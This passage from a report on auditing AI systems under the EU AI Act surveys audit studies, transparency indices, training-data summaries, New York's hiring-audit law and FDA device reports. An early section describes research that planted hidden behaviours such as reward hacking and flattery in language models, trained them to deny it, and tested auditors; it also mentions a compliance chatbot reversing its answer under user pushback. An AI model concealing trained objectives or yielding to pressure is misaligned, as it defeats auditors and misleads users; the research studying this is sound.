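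So the ten million real uses contain information that a provider could hardly have obtained before selling the system. Logs and incident reports can capture some of it, if somebody notices that a score belongs to the wrong person.

### Searching for a planted fault

Experimenters can compare kinds of access fairly only if they know what there is to find, so several researchers have planted a fault in a model and tested whether an auditor could discover it.

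Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an early "auditing game" of this kind in 2025. Teams with different levels of access searched a language model for a hidden objective without knowing what it was. The objective was reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. Four teams are too few to tell how much each kind of access helps in general, and the game can't be repeated with people who have learned the answer.

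Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent instead of human teams, and 56 models instead of one. They trained versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained some versions on example conversations and others on documents that described the behaviour, then trained all of them not to admit to it. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in most runs it had one extra tool. It made 16 attempts per model with each set of tools, and an attempt succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

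With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a helper model write many varied pieces of text, which the target continued as if finishing a document. The next two best tools, at 53.2% and 51.6%, also had a helper write inputs and needed no access to the target's internals.

White-box tools did less well. On the group of models where they helped most, their average success rate was 46.9%, against 40.2% for chat alone. On the models that the researchers had trained most thoroughly not to reveal their faults, the tools did slightly worse than chat. With one tool, which altered the target's activations to make it more honest, the success rate fell to 22.3% because targets reported faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads.

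A model's internals may be more informative than these results suggest, because the agent often had the right clue and did not use it. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. A white-box tool picked out features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. It also neglected black-box tools, never asking the target to continue a text in two thirds of the runs where it could have. The results therefore reflect the skill of a fairly weak auditor as much as the value of the access, and a stronger auditor might learn more from the internals. Behaviours trained in on purpose may also be easier to find than those that arise by accident.

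Here, too, the black-box access was broader than what a customer of the Vienna company has. The agent could talk to the language model directly and set its instructions, while a customer can only submit a CV and read a number.

In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026), by contrast, a white-box method often indicated substantial bias in a language model's predictions where an ordinary black-box test showed little. A steering vector is a pattern that an auditor adds to a model's activations to strengthen or weaken a particular concept. It changes the concept more cleanly than rewording the input, which usually changes other things as well. The researchers checked whether the bias was real by varying the inputs in a different way, and this confirmed the risk. Black-box access was therefore enough to show this bias once somebody had chosen a better test. Access to the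 internals helped mainly by revealing that the first test had missed something.

### Auditing models that produce a score

*Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026) studied models that score hospital patients, much as a CV tool scores applicants. Liu and Yang trained small neural networks on simulated patients to predict deaths from a type of brain haemorrhage. In most of the networks they planted a relationship, such as a risk that rises once a laboratory value passes a threshold. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then had to work out what each network computed.

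When Astra could read the weights but not run any calculations, it recovered the relationship in all 12 runs on networks of 353 weights, but became unreliable at 3,457 weights. With a calculator, it succeeded in all 39 runs, on networks of up to 38,401 weights, and it did as well when it could only query a network as when it could also see the weights. The researchers had trained one network on records that left out many deaths among women farmers over 65, who made up about 4% of the patients. Astra found that group in all six runs. As in the career-gap problem, nobody had told the auditor which group to look at.

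In a second experiment in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models on real data from a large stroke trial and made 24 copies, each with one flaw. Some copies underestimated the risk for a group of patients, while others reversed the effect of a known risk factor or made the risk jump at an arbitrary value. Astra audited all 32 models three times, using only queries and without knowing which had a flaw. It found the flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on flawed copies. The three misses were all on the copy with the smallest reversal. A run typically took 16 minutes.

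False alarms were a bigger problem. Of 1,089 reported problems that a program could check against the model, 60% failed the check. Most of these described a real but very small effect, though 15% of the 1,089 did not turn up in the model at all. In the runs that found a planted flaw, Astra nearly always listed it first. This ranking is of limited help because Astra also reported problems in 21 of the 24 runs on models without a planted flaw, and the first item on those lists was often wrong. An authority that used such an auditor on a hundred hiring tools would need to check every finding, which a program could do with more queries.

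Liu and Yang also wrote a script that uses no language model, and it found all 24 flaws. They wrote it knowing which three kinds of flaw to look for, but their instructions to Astra named the same three kinds. The experiment therefore can't show how well Astra would find a flaw that nobody had described.

These results are encouraging for an authority that has only an account and a budget for queries, but the method would probably work less well on a hiring tool. The stroke models take 25 fixed inputs, such as age and blood pressure, while a CV is free text, and there is no comparable way to cover everything an applicant might write.

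Queries also can't show whether a model's predictions about people are accurate. Of the 601 unexpected relationships Astra listed in the models without planted flaws, only 11% held among patients who joined the trial later. To find out whether the Vienna company's tool recognises good workers, an auditor would need to know how well the hired applicants did the job and how well those the employer rejected would have done it.

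### Judging the documents

Much of the examination that the AI Act provides for consists of reading, which language models can do quickly. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models judge compliance with the Act. Almost no real technical documentation for high-risk systems is public, so the researchers had a language model write 120 excerpts about invented systems, for purposes such as hiring and credit scoring. They instructed it to include a violation in about two thirds of the excerpts.

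Three legal experts read each excerpt and rated, from 1 to 5, how likely the system was to comply with one article of the Act. They agreed only moderately, scoring 0.651 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For one credit-scoring system, they gave ratings of 1, 5 and 5.

Ten language models then did the same task. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the experts' middle rating, with an agreement of 0.863 on a similar scale, and was more than one point away in only 7 of the 120 cases. OpenAI's o3 mini was the most lenient, rating 54% of the excerpts above the experts' middle rating. When the researchers told GPT-4o to be harsh, it became less lenient but also less accurate. These models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. An authority with files from fifty vendors could reasonably use a model to decide which to read first,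 but Marino and colleagues warn that developers could word their documents to get better ratings from the model.

Many companies will start with an online checker that asks about their system and produces a report. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 of these tools. Ten could help a user decide whether a system is banned or high-risk, but only four or five covered any given requirement in Articles 9 to 15, such as data quality, logs or accuracy. None checked whether the user's answers were complete or consistent.

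The researchers also invented six cases, including a CV-screening tool, and collected 48 reports on them from the eight checkers that use questionnaires. On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained a hedge such as "may", and the figure was 83% for the European Commission's checker. Some of this caution is justified because the law often depends on facts the checker doesn't have, but the reports frequently left out which facts were missing. One chatbot wrongly classified a system as prohibited, then changed its answer to high-risk when the user objected. The user was right in this case, but a provider could also argue a chatbot out of a correct answer.

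Tao and colleagues consider the checkers useful only for early orientation, which is fair, and some checkers are presented as nothing more. The danger is that a small company will file a checker's report and believe it has done its conformity assessment.

A tool called TERE4AI goes further and reads a system's documentation, though not its code. Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026), in *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, tested it on two open-source projects, a program that ranks résumés and one that analyses medical scans. The tool looks for 44 facts that help to determine the risk level, but it could not find 38 of them for the résumé program and 39 for the other. Even with so little information about what the systems do, it produced 250 tailored requirements for what they should do. When five AI ethics experts rated a sample of 37, the majority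 considered nearly all of them correct. Nobody had written these documents to satisfy Annex IV, so documentation written for that purpose would presumably contain more of the 44 facts.

In all of these studies, a reader can't verify a file's claims from its text alone. Suppose the Vienna company writes in its file that applicants with and without career gaps score within two points of each other on average. A lawyer or a language model can assess whether two points is a defensible limit and whether the company has explained its method. Neither can tell from the text whether anybody ran the test, whether the true difference was two points or nine, or which version of the language model the company was using that day. In *AIReg-Bench*, the experts could rate a system as very likely to comply even though it did not exist.

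### When a changed system is still the one assessed

Even an accurate file describes a particular version of a system. In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act*, Ferrario (2026) asks when a system that keeps changing is still the one the provider assessed.

One of Ferrario's examples is a tool that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease among older people, the provider retrains the tool overnight for about a month and adds new fairness constraints. The hospital's own engineers make further changes. Accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists it is the same system, but many clinicians disagree and want a new assessment. Twelve hospitals and other institutions have bought licences.

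Ferrario applies a philosophical account of artefact identity to AI systems. On this account, a system remains the same over time if it keeps its technical function, the commitments that define proper functioning (such as accuracy, fairness and explainability), and the degree to which it fulfils them. Adding the new fairness constraints to the emergency tool changes its commitments, so it is no longer the same system unless its provider had planned for such changes. This is close to the Act's rule on substantial modifications.

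By these tests, the CV tool also stopped being the same system when the update made it less fair to women. This is hard to measure because Ferrario combines all the commitments into a single level, which could stay the same if the update made the tool more accurate overall but less fair. I think an authority would do better to check each commitment separately. It would also have to allow some tolerance, since results vary a little from month to month and otherwise no system would count as the same one after its first update. Choosing that tolerance takes much the same judgement as deciding whether a modification is substantial.

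The problem also arises with copies. In another of Ferrario's examples, a vendor offers airports two face-recognition systems built on the same open-source models, one of them faster and much more expensive. Whether they are the same system depends on whether speed is one of the commitments that count. Ferrario argues that the Act has no test of its own for such cases, though sector rules and standards may supply one.

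This affects how far evidence from one customer applies to another. The fall in the number of women on shortlists would show up only if somebody combined the figures from hundreds of employers. That makes sense only if all the employers use the same system, and they may have different versions, settings and instructions to the language model. Ferrario recommends that providers state the intended purpose precisely enough to test, and that they report performance in a standard form so that others can compare versions. The paper is conceptual, and Ferrario has not tried these proposals on a real system.

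### Documents and independent detection

Providers decide how much of this evidence to create, and their interests differ from an auditor's. In Burnat and Davidson's model of an AI vendor that can be punished only on the basis of evidence, the penalty the vendor expects is

size of the penalty × probability of harm × (*p* + Δ).

Here *p* stands for evidence from channels the vendor can influence, such as its documentation, the access it grants and the monitoring its customers do. Δ stands for what an auditor or regulator can detect independently. The vendor is no more open than buyers require, because more openness costs money and makes a penalty more likely.

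With the values in Burnat and Davidson's example, a vendor that meets the buyers' requirement has an 18% chance of producing usable evidence against itself if its customers don't monitor the system at all. Doubling the required openness would raise this to 33%. So documentation duties do some good in the model, but each further step adds less than the one before. Independent detection has no such limit. In the example it is worth the vendor's while to prevent all harm once Δ reaches about 0.42, so auditors need not find everything. (Δ measures exposure to enforcement and is not strictly a probability.)

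The conclusion assumes a single vendor that makes its choice once and has no competitors or reputation to protect. It also assumes that prevention always works if the vendor spends enough on it, that the strength of enforcement is fixed in advance, and that everybody knows how risky the system is. The last assumption fits the Vienna company badly, because the company doesn't know that the update has harmed anyone. Fear of a penalty can't make a company repair a fault it doesn't know about, but that fear might persuade the company to rerun its paired CVs after every update.

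Burnat and Davidson also warn that audits can become a formality and then add little to Δ. They derive the prediction that where outsiders gain independent access, the gap between the performance vendors report and the performance others measure should shrink. They suggest testing this in fields such as medical devices, credit scoring and public-sector hiring.

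## Studies of published documents, registers and mandated bias audits

No outsider can yet read a file written under Annex IV, so researchers have studied what companies and public bodies already publish. They draw up a list of items, search for each one, and count how many they find. The count doesn't show whether the documents are accurate, and researchers often can't tell whether a missing document doesn't exist or the company just hasn't published it.

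### Model cards

A model card is a page that describes a model. In 2024, Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing models and data sets. Fewer than half of the models on the platform had a card, and owners rarely filled in the sections on limitations and environmental impact.

*Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) repeated the count in September 2026 and found a card for 66.4% of about three million models. The apparent progress is uncertain because the study checked only that the file existed and would have counted a blank one.

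They also searched for mentions of the AI Act in more than 4.2 million cards for models, data sets and demonstration apps. Two coders sorted the 2,000 hits by hand. Many were false matches, partly because the search term "aia" is also the code for the Arosi language. The 1,394 genuine mentions amount to about one card in 3,000.

Four fifths of those were short statements in which owners declared that their model complied or that users were responsible for compliance, usually without explaining how. One owner argued that a model was too small to count as general-purpose under the Act, citing a computing threshold that appears only in the Commission's non-binding guidelines.

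The one-in-3,000 figure doesn't measure compliance, because the Act doesn't require a card to mention it and most open-source models are exempt from much of the documentation. A smaller study by Mamirov and colleagues, summarised by Mojica-Hanke and colleagues, is more relevant because it scored 100 model cards against Annex IV. It found that the cards usually included technical details but mostly lacked information on safety and on how to interpret the model. Few of the cards' owners had to follow Annex IV, so the result shows how far ordinary practice is from the law's requirements, not how many people are breaking the law.

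Readers of these pages could in principle catch false claims, but few seem to try. In more than a million discussion threads, the researchers found 15 that alleged a breach of the Act. One user opened ten of them, and other users reported that person as a spammer in three.

### Scores for model developers

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led from Stanford University, covers fewer developers in much more detail. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses the size of its training data. Seven companies submitted reports on themselves, and the researchers collected public information on the other six. Two people scored every item independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then respond, and their responses raised the average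 score by almost ten points.

The final average was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, Writer 72 and AI21 Labs 66. Anthropic (46, though one passage gives 43), Google (41), Amazon (39) and OpenAI (35) were in the middle, and Midjourney and xAI were last with 14 each. Some topics did far worse than others:

| Topic | What earns points | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of training data | Size, languages, subject areas, outside access | 15% |
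| Usage data | Amount, type and location of use | 25% |
| Computing power | Hardware, energy, emissions | 26% |
| Impact | Products and customers that rely on the model | 29% |
| Sources of data | Public, licensed, user and synthetic data | 31% |
| Risks | Risk tests, outside evaluators | 32% |
| Safeguards for use by others | Protections and advice for companies that build on the model | 75% |

Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their model could do, but only four published the results of risk tests when they released the model. None disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data, so readers can't tell whether a good result reflects ability or memorized answers. All 13 published a log of changes to their models, which could have helped in the Vienna case. But six didn't explain how they number and retire versions, so a company building on one of those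 models might not know which version it was getting.

The average had been 58 in 2024, and the researchers describe the fall as a reversal of earlier progress. I would not put much weight on the size of the drop, because the researchers replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, left only nine unchanged and made several others stricter. The number of companies that sent in a report also fell from 14 to seven. Particular cases provide better evidence of a decline. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

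To test their own thoroughness, the researchers also had an AI agent search the same kinds of sources for the six companies that sent no report. On average, the agent found relevant information that the human team had missed on 13 of the 100 indicators, and the humans found information that the agent had missed on eight. The researchers used both sets of findings, but the differences show that "no information found" depends partly on who is looking.

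Companies earn points for disclosing information, whatever it shows. A developer that published terrible safety results would outscore one with excellent results that published nothing. For some items, a company can earn the point by stating that it doesn't have the information and naming the supplier that does. These rules are reasonable for a transparency index, but they mean that IBM's score of 95 is not evidence that its models are safer than xAI's or that its statements are more accurate.

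### Agents

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied products built on such models. They chose 30 widely used AI agents on sale at the end of 2025 and looked for 45 pieces of information about each. Seven experts each took a group of questions, and a second person reviewed every answer. The companies had four weeks to send corrections, but only four in 30 sent substantive comments.

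The team found no information for 227 of the 1,350 entries overall, including 135 of the 240 on safety. Business agents, some of them advertised for human-resources work, lacked 66% of the safety information, compared with 44% for chat products. Of the 30 agents, 25 had no public internal safety results and 23 had no public information on outside testing.

Only four agents had a document that evaluated the agent itself rather than the language model inside it. An employer using one of the others as a recruiter could read about the model's general safety but would not learn how often the agent sent a rejection to the wrong applicant, which depends on the tools and permissions around the model.

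The index relies on public documents in English and Mandarin, and its authors ran no tests. They marked missing information "none found" unless they could confirm that it didn't exist. This caution is right because some companies may have tested their agents carefully and kept the results private. HubSpot, for instance, names the firm that tried to break into its agent platform but publishes neither the method nor the results, so readers can't tell whether the platform passed.

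### Summaries of training data

The public summary of training content is required by law, unlike most model cards. Every company uses the same template, so researchers can see whether a company has answered each question.

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) turns the template into 242 checks. A summary gets a full mark, half a mark or none on each check, and important questions count for more. The paper combines the marks into two grades, one for transparency (whether the information is present and clear) and one for usefulness (whether someone such as a copyright holder could act on it). One researcher scored each summary and another verified the scores.

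In January 2026, five months after the duty began for new models, they found five documents to grade. None came from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The summary for Apertus, a Swiss public project, scored best, with an A and an A+. The worst, with a D and an F, was a page about Microsoft's Phi-4 that may not have been intended as the official summary. Microsoft answered the question of whether it had trained the model on public data by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

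The number grew quickly once the AI Office could impose fines:

| Count | Summaries found | Models apparently missing one |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 5 | Not counted |
| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 20 |
| Latest running count | 80 | 46 |

The August figures come from *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), a post by AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin research group to which two of the three researchers belong. At that point the group had found a summary from only one Chinese company, MiniMax. Its running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now also includes Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek. The AI Office had meanwhile written to more than 30 companies about copyright and missing summaries. I find it hard to think of a better explanation for the change than these letters or the threat of fines, though the timing doesn't prove that either caused it.

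Quality did not improve as much. Nearly all the top grades among the 64 summaries graded so far went to small or publicly funded developers, such as the French company Pleias. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has a C and a D+. In August, AI Accountability Lab reported that no provider had named the websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most mentioned Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which edition they used. A newspaper would need both facts to find out whether a model's developer copied its articles.

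The researchers grade companies as if the template's optional questions were compulsory, so a company could do everything the law requires and still lose marks. Their count of missing summaries depends on which models they think need one, which is debatable for modified versions of a model. For example, OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and this may be lawful if the two are similar enough.

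More seriously, the method can reward a false answer. Follow-up questions count only if they apply, so a company that admits using synthetic data must describe it well to keep its marks, while one that falsely answers "no" can skip the description and get a higher grade. The researchers have no way to detect the false answer, and the regulator may not detect it either. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, the Commission will not audit the content of summaries, though it can act on complaints and on alerts from its scientific panel.

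California has required similar summaries since January 2026, and Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, finds the early ones vague too. OpenAI's mentions public internet sources, licensed data, synthetic data and user data, which would describe almost any large model. Orr also objects to the whole approach, arguing that even a complete list would not explain why a company chose some data and rejected other data, and that those decisions determine whose interests the company protects. Documents written afterwards also tend to make a messy process look orderly.

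Orr is right that a list of sources explains little, but a company's reasons are even harder to check than the contents of its data. A newspaper can search a named edition of Common Crawl for its own articles, but a company's stated reasons could be the tidy story that Orr warns about.

### Registers of algorithms in government

Public bodies face fewer trade-secret objections to disclosure, and registers in two European countries show what these bodies disclose. The EU database will eventually cover some of the systems in those registers.

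When the Dutch government opened its algorithm register in December 2022, there was no general legal duty to register. Municipalities, ministries and agencies use it to describe what an algorithm is for, which data it uses, how staff can intervene, and what risks they have considered. The United Kingdom's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, introduced in 2021, covers similar information in a short explanation for the public and a longer technical record. In February 2024 the British government made the standard compulsory for central departments. The requirement applies to tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly, except security-sensitive tools.

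By January 2025 the compulsory British register had only 33 records, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, while the voluntary Dutch one had several hundred. Both have grown since.

The number of algorithms in the Dutch register, however, was a poor measure of how much AI the government used. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit published a survey of 70 central government organisations, which reported 433 AI systems that they were using or trying out. Only about 5% of those systems were in the register. Many registered algorithms are simple calculation rules, such as those that work out a benefit, so a register can grow quickly and still omit most AI systems.

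The Court could calculate a share because it asked the organisations directly for the total number of systems, which someone who only reads the register can't know. The organisations also told the Court that they had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems. Readers of the register would probably never have learned this, because an organisation is unlikely to have registered a system it hasn't assessed.

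Agencies write the entries in both registers themselves. A resident can learn from an entry that a city uses software to select welfare recipients for checks, but not whether the software selects the right people. That the city uses such software at all is often the hardest thing to find out, and knowing it is enough to start a freedom-of-information request.

### What New York requires of employers

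New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, enforced since 5 July 2023, lets employers use an automated tool to help decide on hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Before using the tool, the employer must publish a summary of the results and give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one.

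The audit compares men with women, racial and ethnic groups with one another, and combinations such as Black women with white men. It does not cover age or disability. For a tool that selects people, the central figure for each group is

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group.

If a tool selects 40 of 200 applicants in one group and 50 of 200 in another, the selection rates are 20% and 25%, and the impact ratio is 0.80. American regulators have long used four fifths as a rule of thumb, treating a lower ratio as a sign of possible discrimination. New York's law sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without violating this law, though anyone suing under discrimination law could use the published ratio as evidence.

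With so few applicants, 0.80 is an imprecise estimate. Statisticians usually calculate the uncertainty on a logarithmic scale, where the standard error is

√(1/40 − 1/200 + 1/50 − 1/200) ≈ 0.187.

The logarithm of 0.80 is −0.223. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives a 95% interval of about 0.55 to 1.15. The data are compatible with a tool that selects the first group little more than half as often as the second, and also with one that slightly favours the first group. With ten times as many applicants and the same selection rates, the interval would shrink to about 0.71 to 0.90. That would be good evidence of a real difference, but it wouldn't show whether the true ratio is above or below four fifths. The law doesn't require auditors to publish an interval, but the summary must give the number of applicants, so a reader can calculate one.

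Even a precise ratio doesn't show what caused the difference. The groups may have had different qualifications, or the employer may have advertised the job where few strong candidates from one group would see it. A ratio of 1.00 also doesn't prove that a tool is good, because a lottery would score about 1.00 without identifying competent candidates.

For the many tools that produce a score instead of a selection, the city's rules require auditors to compare the share of each group that scores above the median for everyone in the audit. This can miss large disparities in who gets interviewed, because employers usually interview far fewer than half of their applicants. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The audit reports a ratio of 1.00. If the top 100 scores belong to 70 men and 30 women and the employer interviews only those applicants, the ratio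 of women's to men's interview rates is 0.43.

The period an audit covers also affects its result. Imagine that New York employers had used the Vienna company's tool, with equal numbers of men and women applying. For eight months, half of each group scores above the median. For the four months after the update, 37.5% of the women and 62.5% of the men do, a ratio of 0.60. An auditor who looked only at those four months would flag the tool. Over the whole year, however, the averages are 45.8% and 54.2%, and the published ratio is 0.85, which is above four fifths. Cen and Alur point out that the rules let an auditor exclude particular periods of data if the summary discloses it, so two honest auditors could report very different ratios for this tool.

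Even so, the law has led to the publication of independent auditors' figures on how different groups fared with a tool, which is rare. If an annual audit had covered the right months, it would have been more likely to expose the career-gap problem than any other public document described so far. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, reviewed a collection of these audits for their auditing firm, Eticas, and still saw problems with the choice of metrics, the groups covered and the reliability of the data. Eticas has developed software for such audits, so they have a commercial interest in the subject but also more experience with it than most critics.

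### Few audits, and an ambiguous silence

Ten weeks after enforcement began, Fleischer-Black had found five companies' audit results, helped by tips from lawyers and auditors (*NYC AI Audit Law*).

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports a more systematic search, in which 155 students looked for the required documents on the websites of 391 employers, as a job applicant might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. By early November 2024, 116 audits were publicly known across the city.

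The students found no audit for 373 of the 391 employers, but the study can't show how many of these were breaking the law. Some may not have used an automated tool. Others may have used one that the law doesn't cover, since the city's rules apply only if a tool's output is the sole basis for the decision, outweighs every other criterion, or can overrule a human conclusion. An employer whose recruiters look at the score and also read the CV can decide that the law doesn't apply, and it doesn't have to tell anyone. The students may also have missed a few audits on badly organised websites. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can't tell an employer with no duty from one that is ignoring its duty.

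The same freedom makes the published audits hard to interpret. Nearly all the impact ratios that the students found were above 0.8, which may mean that most hiring tools treat groups fairly evenly, or that employers with bad results didn't publish them. An employer that receives a bad result can drop the tool or ask its lawyers whether the tool was ever covered, and in either case the public may never see the audit. I therefore expect the published figures to look better than the full set, though nobody knows by how much.

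To measure compliance, researchers would first need to know which employers use a covered tool. Students can't demand that information, but the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, is in a much better position to get it.

### The Comptroller's review

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement, from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its own checks.

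The department had relied mainly on complaints and received two. This may be partly because the city's telephone hotline sent most of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the wrong place. A more basic reason is that candidates who get no notice don't know there is anything to complain about, so relying on complaints works worst against the employers that disclose the least. According to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had the most trouble identifying violations when an employer neither disclosed its use of AI nor posted an audit.

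The department had also looked at 32 companies and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). These were not proven violations, and one company can account for several. Still, the gap suggests that a regulator's low count of violations may reflect how it checks more than how well companies comply. The same caution applies to the first reports from authorities under the AI Act.

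The review made 13 recommendations, most of which the department agreed to adopt, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Law firms have since told employers to expect stricter enforcement. In August 2026, two lawyers writing about new rules on AI in employment still described the law mainly in terms of the gaps the Comptroller had found (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

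The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study and a published report on how algorithmic tools, including those covered by the 2021 law, affect employees. A city agency could ask employers which tools they use, which would give researchers the denominator that the students lacked. But the new law concerns effects on employees, and applicants rejected by a hiring tool do not become employees of that company.

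## Incident reports and recalls as evidence about systems in use

Incident reports and recalls show what went wrong with a system while people were using it, whereas published documents and bias audits describe the system at a time someone chose. Most of this evidence comes from the American reporting systems for medical devices and automated vehicles.

### How a report reaches the FDA

A manufacturer must tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would likely cause such harm if it happened again. The normal deadline is 30 days, or five if the company has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Importers and hospitals have reporting duties too, and patients and doctors can report voluntarily. The FDA publishes the reports in a database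 called MAUDE, short for Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience.

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, studied the reports on devices that use machine learning. Their data cover 823 devices and 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products account for 594 of the reports: a laboratory system that identifies microbes, and a blood glucose meter that works with a smartphone app. Their makers may be more conscientious about reporting or have more users, so the counts don't show that either product is bad.

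Companies classified 857 of the 943 events as malfunctions, 84 as injuries and two as deaths. Both people who died had used the glucose meter. Their spouses told the company about the deaths, and nothing in either report linked the death to the meter. One of the injuries involved a patient whose heart analysis came back negative, which a later scan showed was wrong. The company traced the error to a human analyst, not the software. Anyone who counted the labels without reading the descriptions would attribute all three events to AI.

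A low number of reports can also mislead. A system that lets hospital staff monitor patients remotely had only two, but both were about emergency alerts that never reached the right people.

Many reports also lack basic facts:

| Field | Missing for AI devices | Missing for medical devices generally |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether a health professional reported it | 73% | 43% |
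| When the event happened | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

(Babic and colleagues' counts for the second row give 65%, not 73%, but either figure is well above 43%.) The first and third rows matter most for AI. Without a location, nobody can check whether a model fails mainly in hospitals whose patients differ from those in its training data, and a missing date makes it impossible to tell whether the errors began after a software update. The manufacturer isn't always to blame for the gaps, because some users never answered its questions.

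### A form made for broken hardware

The FDA's reporting system dates from a time when medical devices were mostly hardware, such as stents and hip implants. If an implant cracks, a surgeon can identify the broken device and the injured patient, but errors in a model's predictions are often impossible to identify in a single patient.

Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that predicts an 80% chance of disease for a patient who turns out to be healthy. The prediction may still be good, since one in five such patients should be healthy. But if the device gives the same 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 are ill, something is wrong with it. A doctor who sees only a few of those patients would have no reason to file a report.

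They describe three problems that the reporting categories don't fit:

- **Concept drift:** the relationship between the inputs and the outcome changes. A tool built for general admissions may mislead doctors in intensive care, where the same symptoms can mean something else.
- **Covariate shift:** the patients change. A company might train a glucose device on obese younger men and then sell it to older men who are not obese.
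- **Instability:** similar patients get very different results. For example, a skin cancer detector that relies on the contrast between a mole and the skin around it may raise more false alarms for pale patients.

All three can harm people without a malfunction in the ordinary sense, and so can a device that is accurate on average but fails one group of patients. If a tool is so unhelpful that doctors ignore it, nobody reports anything.

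Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers also report every three months on performance, including for different groups of patients, and on significant changes to the training data or conditions of use. This fits the problem much better, though a manufacturer can't report a change in the patients if it doesn't know about it. The FDA recommended in draft guidance from 2025 that manufacturers have a plan for monitoring performance after sale, according to *From Bench to Bedside*, an article on the governance of medical AI. As with the AI Act's monitoring duty, outsiders wouldn't automatically see the figures.

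The AI Act leaves the reporting of deaths and injuries from medical AI to the EU's existing system for devices, so the same weakness could appear in Europe. Besides individual events, EU device law also requires manufacturers to report statistically significant increases in certain less serious incidents. That could catch drift, but only if users recognise the individual errors as incidents.

### Recalls of AI devices

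A recall is stronger evidence than a report, because the company has usually accepted that its product needs correcting. For *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee, Kramer and colleagues searched the FDA's recall database in November 2024 for 950 AI devices. Nearly all had entered the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which a manufacturer shows, often without a clinical trial, that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

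The study found 182 recalls, which involved only 60 of the devices. A recall that covered three devices counted three times. The manufacturers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 to delays or loss of function. At the end of the study, 108 recalls were still open, and 20 of those had been open for more than three years.

Of the 182 recalls, 43.4% came within a year of the device's clearance, about twice the share that an earlier study found for all 510(k) devices. Part of this difference may be because many AI devices are new, and one that the FDA cleared in 2023 can't yet have had a recall in its fourth year. Using a method that allows for this, Lee and colleagues estimated that 3.4% of devices have a first recall within one year and 8.2% within five. So first recalls cluster early, though the comparison with other devices is less certain.

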